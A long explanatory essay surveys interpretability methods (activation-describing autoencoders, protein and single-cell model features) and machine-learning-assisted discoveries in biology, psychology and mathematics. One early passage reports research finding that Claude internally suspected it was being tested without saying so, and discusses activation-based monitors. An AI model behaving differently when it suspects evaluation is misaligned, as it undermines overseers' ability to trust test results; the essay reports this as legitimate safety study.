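One approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a network's activations. Pan and colleagues built training data for this, known as LatentQA, from conversations in which an instruction fixed the answer in advance. For example, if the instruction was to talk about quantum mechanics, researchers know the correct answer when they ask what the topic is. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles.

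But researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also found that simple rewordings of a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can make a plausible guess without using the activations.

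The natural language autoencoders that they developed at Anthropic need neither questions nor known answers. Training works like this:

1. Record the activations at one layer while the target model reads some text.
2. Insert them into a copy of the model in place of a word, and have that copy write a description.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to a second copy, which tries to reconstruct the activations.
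4. Adjust both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate, and repeat.

The score is

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both copies off with summaries of the text that another model had written, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

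If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the description alone, the description must contain information about them. But the score rewards only reconstruction, so the two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

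The best evidence for the method comes from a case where researchers could check what it suggested against the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

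Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a mouse rhyme instead.

### How much of a description is true?

Many claims in these descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. They also found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes.

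They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. By contrast, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continued on several open models, the descriptions became better at predicting what the model would do but contained more and more unsupported details.

Chen attributes the problem to a score that depends on a single best guess at the activations. Suppose one description fits a value that is always either −1 or 1, while another fits values scattered in a bell curve around 0 with the same spread. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so both descriptions get the same score even though they imply different distributions. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for matching the whole range of activations compatible with it. This kept the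 gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could bring out a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled it, or show that it had silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. Several changes helped, including letting the tool use activations from more than one layer and position.

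Researchers can check all of these false claims by looking up the facts. The most important claims, however, are about what a model represents internally but doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of Claude's responses in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Because nobody can look up whether Claude had the suspicion, the researchers changed conditions that should affect it, for example by rewriting the test questions to sound like ordinary requests. The signs became less common or stayed about the same. This result supports using the signs to compare conditions, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean that a model suspects a test 20% of the time.

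According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Lindsey writes that the team has moved away from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written text may miss more.

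Monitoring seems the right use for these descriptions at present. A monitor only has to alert someone to a problem, which they can then check by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian replies, but a description cited as a finding has to be right by itself.

### Familiar words for unfamiliar networks

When a model describes a network, some of the words may come from the model rather than the network. Ahmed (2026) tested this with small image classifiers in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude Opus 5.5 received all of a network's roughly 125,000 weights as text and had to work out what the network had learned to recognise, without running it.

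For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures, Claude named the dataset with about 90% confidence. It also found a real pattern in the weights that separates the four vehicle categories from the six animal categories. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the categories in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of names it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence.

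Claude also misidentified a network that classified satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy. It described the network as an animal classifier and called one output "frog", although the feature that favours this output responds most to trees.

Claude was good at the arithmetic, but it took the meanings from collections it already knew. Ahmed tested only one model, mostly with single runs and no tools, so other systems may still be able to read weights properly. The result suggests a control for any automatic description, which is to change what the network's parts mean and see whether the description changes too.

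### Microtheories

Another way to put a model's knowledge into words is to ignore its activations and have it write the knowledge down. Nathaniel Weir and colleagues did this in *From Models to Microtheories* (2024). A microtheory is a set of sentences that sums up what a language model holds about a topic. The method has two stages:

1. For many questions on the topic, have the model write sentences from which the answer follows.
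2. Reduce this large store to a small core of sentences that are general and don't repeat one another.

In a made-up example, "iron is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity" imply that an iron nail conducts electricity, and the second sentence also helps answer many other questions. When Weir and colleagues added microtheories to a general body of text such as Wikipedia, a model could trace up to 8% more of its answers to written statements. In a medical test, human judges found that the reduced sets had a higher concentration of important facts than the original store.

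This result comes closest in form to a theory among those in plain language, because a few general sentences account for many answers. People can use the sentences without the model and check them against a textbook. However, the sentences are poor evidence of how the model works, because a model can reach its answers in some other way and then write sentences that imply them. The method also starts from questions that people thought to ask, so it is better suited to organising familiar knowledge than to finding something new.

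### Chess concepts taught without words

A network may also have learned something useful that people have no words for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, given by a list of numbers v. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the activations along the line it preferred with those along a worse line. They then searched for a v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

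v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line)

across many positions. A direction that meets this condition captures something about why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another, though nobody has to know what that something is.

Schut and colleagues kept only the candidate concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then checked whether that version's choices improved in other positions of the same kind. They judged novelty by how much better AlphaZero's own games accounted for the concept than human games did.

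Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the concepts. Next, they saw the moves that AlphaZero would have chosen, with no verbal explanation of the ideas behind them. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four did better than on the first set.

Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from practice or luck. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as that the right move in these puzzles often looks odd. A larger study could compare players taught the concepts with players who saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions.

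If the effect is real, it is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge consists of statements. Michie's highest grade of machine learning required a description that makes people better at a task. Here people seem to have improved by studying well-chosen examples, without such a description. A grandmaster can use what they learned in a game without AlphaZero, but cannot put it into a sentence that another player could check.

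## When does a finding about a model become knowledge of nature or behaviour?

AlphaZero and the grandmasters play the same game by the same rules, so an idea that works for the program can work for a person. A model of proteins or human choices, however, learns only from records of its subject, so researchers have to work out what some part of the model does, turn that into a claim about proteins or people, and find independent support for that claim.

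### What does a part of the model do?

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with brains for decades, and Hu and colleagues use that experience to distinguish several claims that people tend to confuse.

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Language models, for example, can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove or alter it and check that later computations change as expected.

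Disabling a part of a system can show that the part matters, but not what it does. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so it exaggerates the region's own role. In neural networks, later parts can partly compensate for a deleted attention head, which can make the head look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation they think a part performs, and to predict which quantities should change when they disturb it and which should stay the same.

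Finding out how the parts work together takes further experiments. When a mouse prepares a movement, activity in a region in each half of its brain predicts the movement. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover in time. So either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have concluded from silencing one side alone.

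Even the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different features, although each set of features covers much the same patterns. A biologist who plans a year of experiments around one feature should first check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained.

### Features of proteins

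Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, and turned the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared these with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from the protein database Swiss-Prot:

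| What they compared with the annotations | Most matches in any layer | Kinds of annotation matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features, after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is an important control because Heap and colleagues found that labels for language models with random weights can score about as well as labels for trained ones. Here, shuffling the weights left hundreds of features that respond to single amino acids, but none that matched the biological annotations.

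The totals depend partly on a lenient scoring rule. One feature responds to only two positions in a protein region hundreds of amino acids long. It responds to 1.1% of the amino acids in such regions, but Simon and Zou count a region as found if the feature responds anywhere in it, so the feature finds 100% of them. This rule is reasonable for a feature that marks a particular site within a region, but it doesn't show that the model represents the whole region.

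A feature's match with an annotation shows that the information is present in the model. To test whether ESM-2 uses such information, Simon and Zou chose three features that respond to the repeating pattern of collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. When they increased these features at one glycine, ESM-2 became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. This is good evidence that the collagen features have a specific role in ESM-2's predictions, because the effect appeared where the pattern has its next glycine and the comparison features did not produce it.

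Some features also led to facts about particular proteins. One feature responds to a short sequence called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the exception in another database, InterPro. They found a second missing label in the same way. These facts have independent support, but they were new only to Swiss-Prot. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. That would be more of a discovery, but Simon and Zou say it still needs validation.

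Laboratory measurements support a more general claim. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examines mutations that replace one amino acid with another and counts the positions at which each mutation pushes a feature, such as one for a binding site, below its normal activity. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. Neither the model nor the autoencoder had been trained on results from those tests.

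Other work has produced hypotheses. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, use features of protein models to suggest biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for what keeps nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, stable when heated. The model's features picked out amino acids already known to be stabilising and some new candidates. Testing whether a candidate stabilises the nanobody requires altering that amino acid and measuring the temperature at which the protein unfolds.

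Attention patterns need similar caution. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest attention in some protein models connects amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review notes that this does not prove that the models rely on the protein's shape to make their predictions.

### Genes that are active together

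Geneformer and scGPT are models trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Their developers suggested that the models' attention could reveal which genes regulate which. Suppose gene C switches on both genes A and B. A and B will be active in the same cells, so a model can predict one from the other, but switching off A won't affect B.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested the suggestion on experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and measured how the others responded. The score, called AUROC, is the one that Caruana and colleagues used for their pneumonia models, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking:

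| What ranks the genes | Score |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.703 |
| How much a gene's activity varies between cells | 0.881 |

The last method doesn't use the identity of the gene whose activity the biologists reduced. Some genes vary a lot and tend to respond to many disturbances, and knowing which ones they are was more useful than attention learned from 30 million cells. Kendiukhov also combined three simple measures of each gene, which scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered that score by 0.0004.

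Some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads matched known regulatory relationships better than others. But when Kendiukhov switched off the 50 best-matching heads, the score hardly changed, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly. Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction between information that is present and information that a model uses. In another cell type, attention scored 0.748, clearly higher than correlation at 0.658 but lower than the variability of single genes at 0.866.

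Sparse autoencoders gave similar results. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov found that between 29% and 59% of features matched entries in databases of known biology. But even with data from several tissues added, the features reflected regulation for only five of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

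*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) deletes features and measures which later features change, so the links it finds are causal inside the model. When Kendiukhov checked these links against experiments on real cells, they correctly predicted the direction of the effect 56.4% of the time, barely better than chance. A link can be causal in the model even when the genes it refers to are merely active together in cells.

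The difference between the protein and cell results may come from the training data. Natural selection removes many harmful changes, so the protein sequences that survive contain clues about what a protein needs to work. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store such patterns rather than the physics of folding. Measurements of undisturbed cells contain fewer clues about what switching a gene off would do. Recognising a binding site is also easier than working out what controls a gene, so the protein results are successes at a simpler task.

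### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on such fragments and other human DNA, including the methyl groups that cells attach to it. A classifier that uses Pleiades then learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

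Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company tried to explain the classifier's performance. Researchers could read both a fragment's methylation and its length from the model's activations. They expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. However, the nine autoencoder features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance all closely followed fragment length.

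The researchers then built a model without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. They drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 variables that proved useful in at least 90 of them. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to those variables and tested it on 25 people from a different study:

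| Variables | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Breiman did much the same with the hepatitis patients when he used a random forest to choose a variable for a simple regression. Goodfire improved on this by testing the regression on new patients. But 25 people is a small sample, and the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation.

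Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism. The classifier performed no better than chance on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't simply detecting neurological disease in general.

The result is a promising hypothesis that has had a small independent test but no laboratory confirmation. I think Goodfire is therefore premature in calling it, on its page *Life Sciences*, the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire's more modest description, a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, fits the evidence better.

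Findings about DNA models may be easier to test. The Stowers Institute's *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* reports a method called PISA that shows what such models learn at the level of single bases, the letters of the genetic code. Biologists can test a claim that precise by editing one base and measuring what happens.

### Strategies in tiny networks

Psychologists can test a claim about choices more cheaply than biologists can test one about genes, by asking people or animals to make more choices. They usually write the equations themselves. A common one describes how an animal learns the value of an option:

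new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far each reward moves the value. Anyone who writes this equation assumes that α is constant.

In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted recurrent networks with only one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These tiny networks often predicted choices held back from training better than classical models from reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics, and they matched much larger networks. People usually make too few choices in an experiment to train a network for each person, so the researchers trained a larger network on many people's choices and used it to train the tiny ones.

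A network with one unit carries a single number from one trial to the next. If there are two options and each either pays off or doesn't, a trial can end in four ways. Four curves, one for each ending, therefore show everything that can happen to that number. The standard equation produces straight lines, so a bend in a curve reveals something that the equation leaves out. Here is an invented example in which the reward is 1:

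| Value before the reward | Change if α is always 0.3 | Change in the network | Learning rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.27 | +0.27 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.1 |

An animal may learn more slowly about an option once it values that option highly. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar found learning rates in real data that varied with the animal's current preference. A psychologist can add such a rate to the standard learning equation and no longer need the network.

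If two units predict an animal's choices as well as 50 do, the choices probably depend on about two quantities that the animal keeps track of. The held-back choices are a fair test of this claim about behaviour, but they can't show whether the brain stores those quantities. That would take recordings of neurons.

### Programs that describe behaviour

Castro and colleagues left out the network altogether. In 2025 they searched for short programs that predict choices, using a language model to write the candidates:

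1. Show the language model some existing programs and ask for a better one.
2. Fit the new program's free numbers, such as a learning rate, to each person or animal.
3. Score the program by how well it predicts choices that were not used for fitting.
4. Keep the best programs and go back to step 1.

The search resembles symbolic regression, except that a language model, rather than random mutation, proposes the changes to the programs. The data came from humans, rats and fruit flies that chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models psychologists had written.

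The program makes the predictions itself, so it is transparent by design and does not need to be checked for faithfulness to a network. But it can still be wrong about the mind. Several programs may predict the same choices equally well, as with Breiman's regressions. The language model also names the variables, and a variable called "curiosity" is not evidence that a fruit fly is curious. To decide between two good programs, an experimenter would have to find a situation in which they predict different choices and run that experiment.

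### Finding what a readable theory misses

Researchers can also use a large model to improve a theory without looking inside the model. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they made by further training the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on psychology experiments described in words. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

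They tested Centaur on people whose data it had not trained on. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Model | Average error | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' own models for each experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

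This rule missed some choices, as any rule would, because people are partly unpredictable. Suppose it gets 200 of 1,000 choices wrong. From the data alone, it is hard to tell which of the 200 were random and which followed a pattern the rule misses. If Centaur confidently predicted 50 of them, those 50 are the ones to examine.

In the real data, some people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the two-step rule with a weighted combination of both considerations. The new rule fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read it and use it without Centaur. It still needs a test on new people, because Binz and colleagues used the same experiment to develop the rule and to evaluate it.

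Centaur itself is a poor theory of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. This flaw doesn't affect its use here, which requires only that it predict these particular choices well.

### Does explanatory structure have to be built in?

Posner and colleagues think that reading mechanisms from finished models is the wrong approach to science, because interpretability is "about interpreting the model, not the world". Their argument runs as follows:

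1. Scientific explanations use a few mechanisms again and again. One law of gravity covers apples, moons and tides.
2. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, and a network can predict accurately without representing those mechanisms.
3. If the mechanisms are not in the network, no method of interpretation can find them there.
4. So training itself has to favour reusable mechanisms.

They propose what they call mechanistic world models, in which a mechanism consists of some variables and a rule for how they change. Training would minimise

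complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for not reusing mechanisms + prediction error over all systems

A model trained on the motion of both apples and moons would do better to store one law of gravity for both than to learn it separately for each. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system does all of this, but that larger predictive models might eventually develop such structure on their own.

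The third step is hard to dispute, and the single-cell models and the orbit experiment both illustrate it. The tiny networks support the fourth step. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar got readable strategies by limiting the number of units during training, without having to know the strategies in advance. This answers part of the worry about the force-law experiments, where researchers had used their knowledge of the law to design the network.

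The proposal also fits a wider interest in having AI help write scientific models, not only decode finished ones. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, sets out a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting models. Interpretation is still a separate step, as it was for Castro and colleagues, who could read their program but still had to work out what it implied about the mind.

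But "has to" is too strong. ESM-2 was trained only to predict amino acids, yet Simon and Zou found features in it that correspond to real parts of proteins and helped them find missing labels. Posner and colleagues could fairly reply that a binding site is a part and not a mechanism. Centaur is a harder case for them because it needed no explanatory structure. Binz and colleagues used it only to find where their theory failed, and the improved explanation was in the theory. The fragment length finding, if it holds up, would be a similar case, since biologists would look for its mechanism in cells and not in Pleiades.

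Built-in structure may not be enough for the single-cell models either. If two genes are always active together in the training data, a model with tidy, reusable mechanisms can still get the direction of causation wrong. Posner and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want their models to propose experiments as well as learn from observations. For gene regulation, the experiments may matter more than the model's design, because turning a gene down and measuring the others can distinguish causation from correlation whatever model is fitted to the results.

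## Have trained models led mathematicians to new theorems?

Trained models have helped mathematicians find several new theorems, although people did much of the work of getting from a model to a theorem. Mathematicians can compute as many examples as they like, without measurement error, and they need only a proof to settle what a model suggests, whereas biologists studying genes need experiments.

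### From a suspected relation to a proof

The best-known procedure comes from Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. It amounts to five steps:

1. Suspect that two properties of the same objects are related.
2. Compute both properties for many objects, and train a network to predict one from the other.
3. If the network beats chance on new objects, find out which inputs matter most to it.
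4. Use those inputs to form a conjecture, and look for objects that break it. If some do, revise it.
5. Prove the conjecture by hand.

For step 3, they measure how much the network's error L changes when each input xᵢ changes slightly, and average over all the examples:

importance of input i = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

They illustrate the idea with solids that have flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Suppose a network has to predict how many faces a solid has from its number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area. Volume and surface area should turn out not to matter, so a mathematician might focus on corners and edges and guess Euler's formula, faces = edges − corners + 2. For a cube, which has 12 edges and 8 corners, the formula gives 6 faces.

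### The knot theorem

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone can turn one into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves.

Some knot invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Others, such as volume, come from the natural curved geometry of the space around most knots. Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered relation between the two kinds and trained a network to predict the signature from geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2.

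Three inputs stood out. They describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot. This surface unrolls into a parallelogram with one side described by a real number λ and the other by a complex number μ, which counts as two inputs. A second network given only these three numbers did as well as the first.

The researchers then looked for a simple way to combine the three numbers, and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

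slope = real part of (λ ÷ μ)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and it is usually close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, so the slope is −18.6. The signature is −8, and twice that is −16.

Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two is never large compared with the volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, and every knot with this kind of geometry,

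|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large data sets supported the conjecture, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and another million random knots with 80. But the researchers also tried to break it by building about 36,000 unusual knots from repeated patterns of crossings, and they found counterexamples among these.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* why volume alone cannot bound the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature. Adding q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about 9q but twice the signature by only about 8q, so the gap grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound that depends only on the volume.

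Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, another of the inputs that had mattered to the network, becomes small when there is such a loop. Adding it to the formula gave a statement that the researchers could prove:

|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The constant c has to be at least 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with a correction to the slope for each short loop that winds around the knot an odd number of times.

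The proof, which does not use the network, constructs a surface whose edge is the knot. The volume and the injectivity radius limit how complicated this surface has to be, and an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature from any such surface.

The network provided evidence that a relation existed and a short list of inputs to look at. People supplied the original suspicion, the natural slope, the counterexamples and the proof. A straight line fitted to the slope alone is also right 78% of the time, so the relation didn't need a neural network. But nobody could have fitted that line before someone defined the slope, and Google DeepMind (2021) credits the network with guiding the mathematician Marc Lackenby to the slope.

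### What a proof changes

The theorem would still be true if the knot network had a programming error, because every step of the proof can be checked without the network. The only evidence for the first conjecture was the network's accuracy and the millions of ordinary knots that fitted it, and the conjecture was false. Davies and colleagues warn that results based on such evidence hold only for the kind of objects in the sample.

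A conjecture can also become less dependent on the network before anyone proves it, as in the second case that Davies and colleagues describe. That case concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which mathematicians attach to pairs of reorderings of a list. Each pair also has a diagram, in which the dots are reorderings and each arrow swaps two items. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the diagram determines the polynomial even without the labels that show which items each arrow swaps.

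A network learned to predict the polynomials from unlabelled diagrams with reasonable accuracy. The researchers examined the parts of each diagram that mattered most to the network's predictions. Swaps involving the first or last item in the list were unusually common in those parts, although the network had never received the labels. This led them to a way of splitting every diagram into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from those pieces.

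The theorem doesn't settle the old conjecture, because finding this particular split requires the labels. Davies and colleagues conjectured that the formula works for any split of the same general kind, which would settle the old conjecture. They checked this on about three million diagrams, and on more than 130,000 from longer lists. The checks don't use the network, so its accuracy is now a minor reason to believe the new conjecture. As with the knots, though, there could be a counterexample of a kind that nobody has sampled.

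### Murmurations

An elliptic curve is a certain type of equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank describes how many solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. The rank can be very hard to compute, but it is easy to count solutions modulo a prime p. Number theorists record the result as

aₚ = p + 1 − (number of solutions modulo p, plus one "at infinity")

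The example has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5.

In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple classifiers could predict a curve's rank from its list of aₚ values. Logistic regression, for example, distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% precision. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve 'Murmurations' Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), they didn't know why it worked so well, so Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out. Pozdnyakov took about 10,000 curves with similar conductors (the conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is). He averaged aₚ separately for rank 0 and rank 1, and the averages formed two waves.

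He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give figures for a smaller group of curves, with conductors from 200 to 400. These are four of the 25 primes they list:

| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and therefore lower values of aₚ. At the prime 53, however, the order is reversed. The waves keep their shape when the conductors and the primes grow together, even though the new averages involve entirely different curves. The discoverers named the waves murmurations, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

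The same wave appears in principal component analysis, one of the simplest machine learning methods. It finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from one example to another. When He and colleagues applied it to the curves without giving it the ranks, the weights on the primes formed the murmuration pattern.

The discovery was also partly luck. The database Pozdnyakov used happened to list curves by conductor, and most other orders would have hidden the pattern. Experts also usually rescale aₚ, which makes the waves much smaller, but Pozdnyakov was too inexperienced to do so.

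### Which murmurations have been proved?

In *Murmurations*, Zubrilina (2023) proved the first case and gave an exact formula for the wave. The theorem is about modular forms, a large family of functions with coefficients that play the same role as aₚ. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but such forms are a small fraction of the family, so the average over the whole family can follow the formula even if the average over elliptic curves does not.

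In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, Sawin and Sutherland (2025) conjectured the first explicit formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves themselves. They sorted the curves by height, which measures the size of the numbers in their equations, instead of by conductor. They proved a related theorem in which numbers without small prime factors replace primes, and large computations agreed with the conjecture. For the original ordering by conductor, they call the prospects of proving even a partial result "grim". The evidence for the pattern Pozdnyakov saw therefore still comes from computed examples, including more than a billion curves that Sutherland generated.

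Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *On murmurations*, found that Zubrilina's proof used a misstated formula and left out a factor that should vary from one term of a sum to the next. For modular forms of weight 2, the kind that correspond to elliptic curves, this factor is always 1, so the omission matters only for higher weights. Nelson and colleagues supplied a corrected proof, and the theorem stands. Comparing the theorem's formula with more data would not have repaired the proof, because that formula was already correct.

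Theory has also begun to improve the classifiers. Hua and Mok (2026), in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, conjecture that coefficients at powers of primes follow the same wave as those at primes, and prove it for a family of modular forms of weight 2. They then gave a linear classifier extra inputs based on squares and cubes of primes. Its accuracy at predicting the root number, which is thought to show whether a curve's rank is even or odd, rose by 0.74 percentage points on average. Hua and Mok treat the two results separately because the theorem is a reason to try the extra inputs but doesn't guarantee that they help.

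### Results from inside a network

In the knot and murmuration cases, researchers learned which inputs mattered but didn't work out a network's algorithm. Huang, Jackson and Lee tried to do that and got a new algorithm for a known problem.

The problem concerns Dyck paths, which are walks with equal numbers of steps up and down that never go below their starting height. A rule called the zeta map turns each path into another one. Mathematicians use this map to connect two definitions of an important family of polynomials. They already had several algorithms for computing it.

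In *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), Huang, Jackson and Lee trained a transformer with one attention head on 742,900 paths with 13 steps up and 13 down. It learned the map from input paths to output paths perfectly. They then looked at which input steps the transformer attended to as it wrote each output step. It started at the highest points of the path and moved along the steps down from there, paying almost no attention to steps up. When they blocked all attention to steps up, accuracy fell by only 1.5%.

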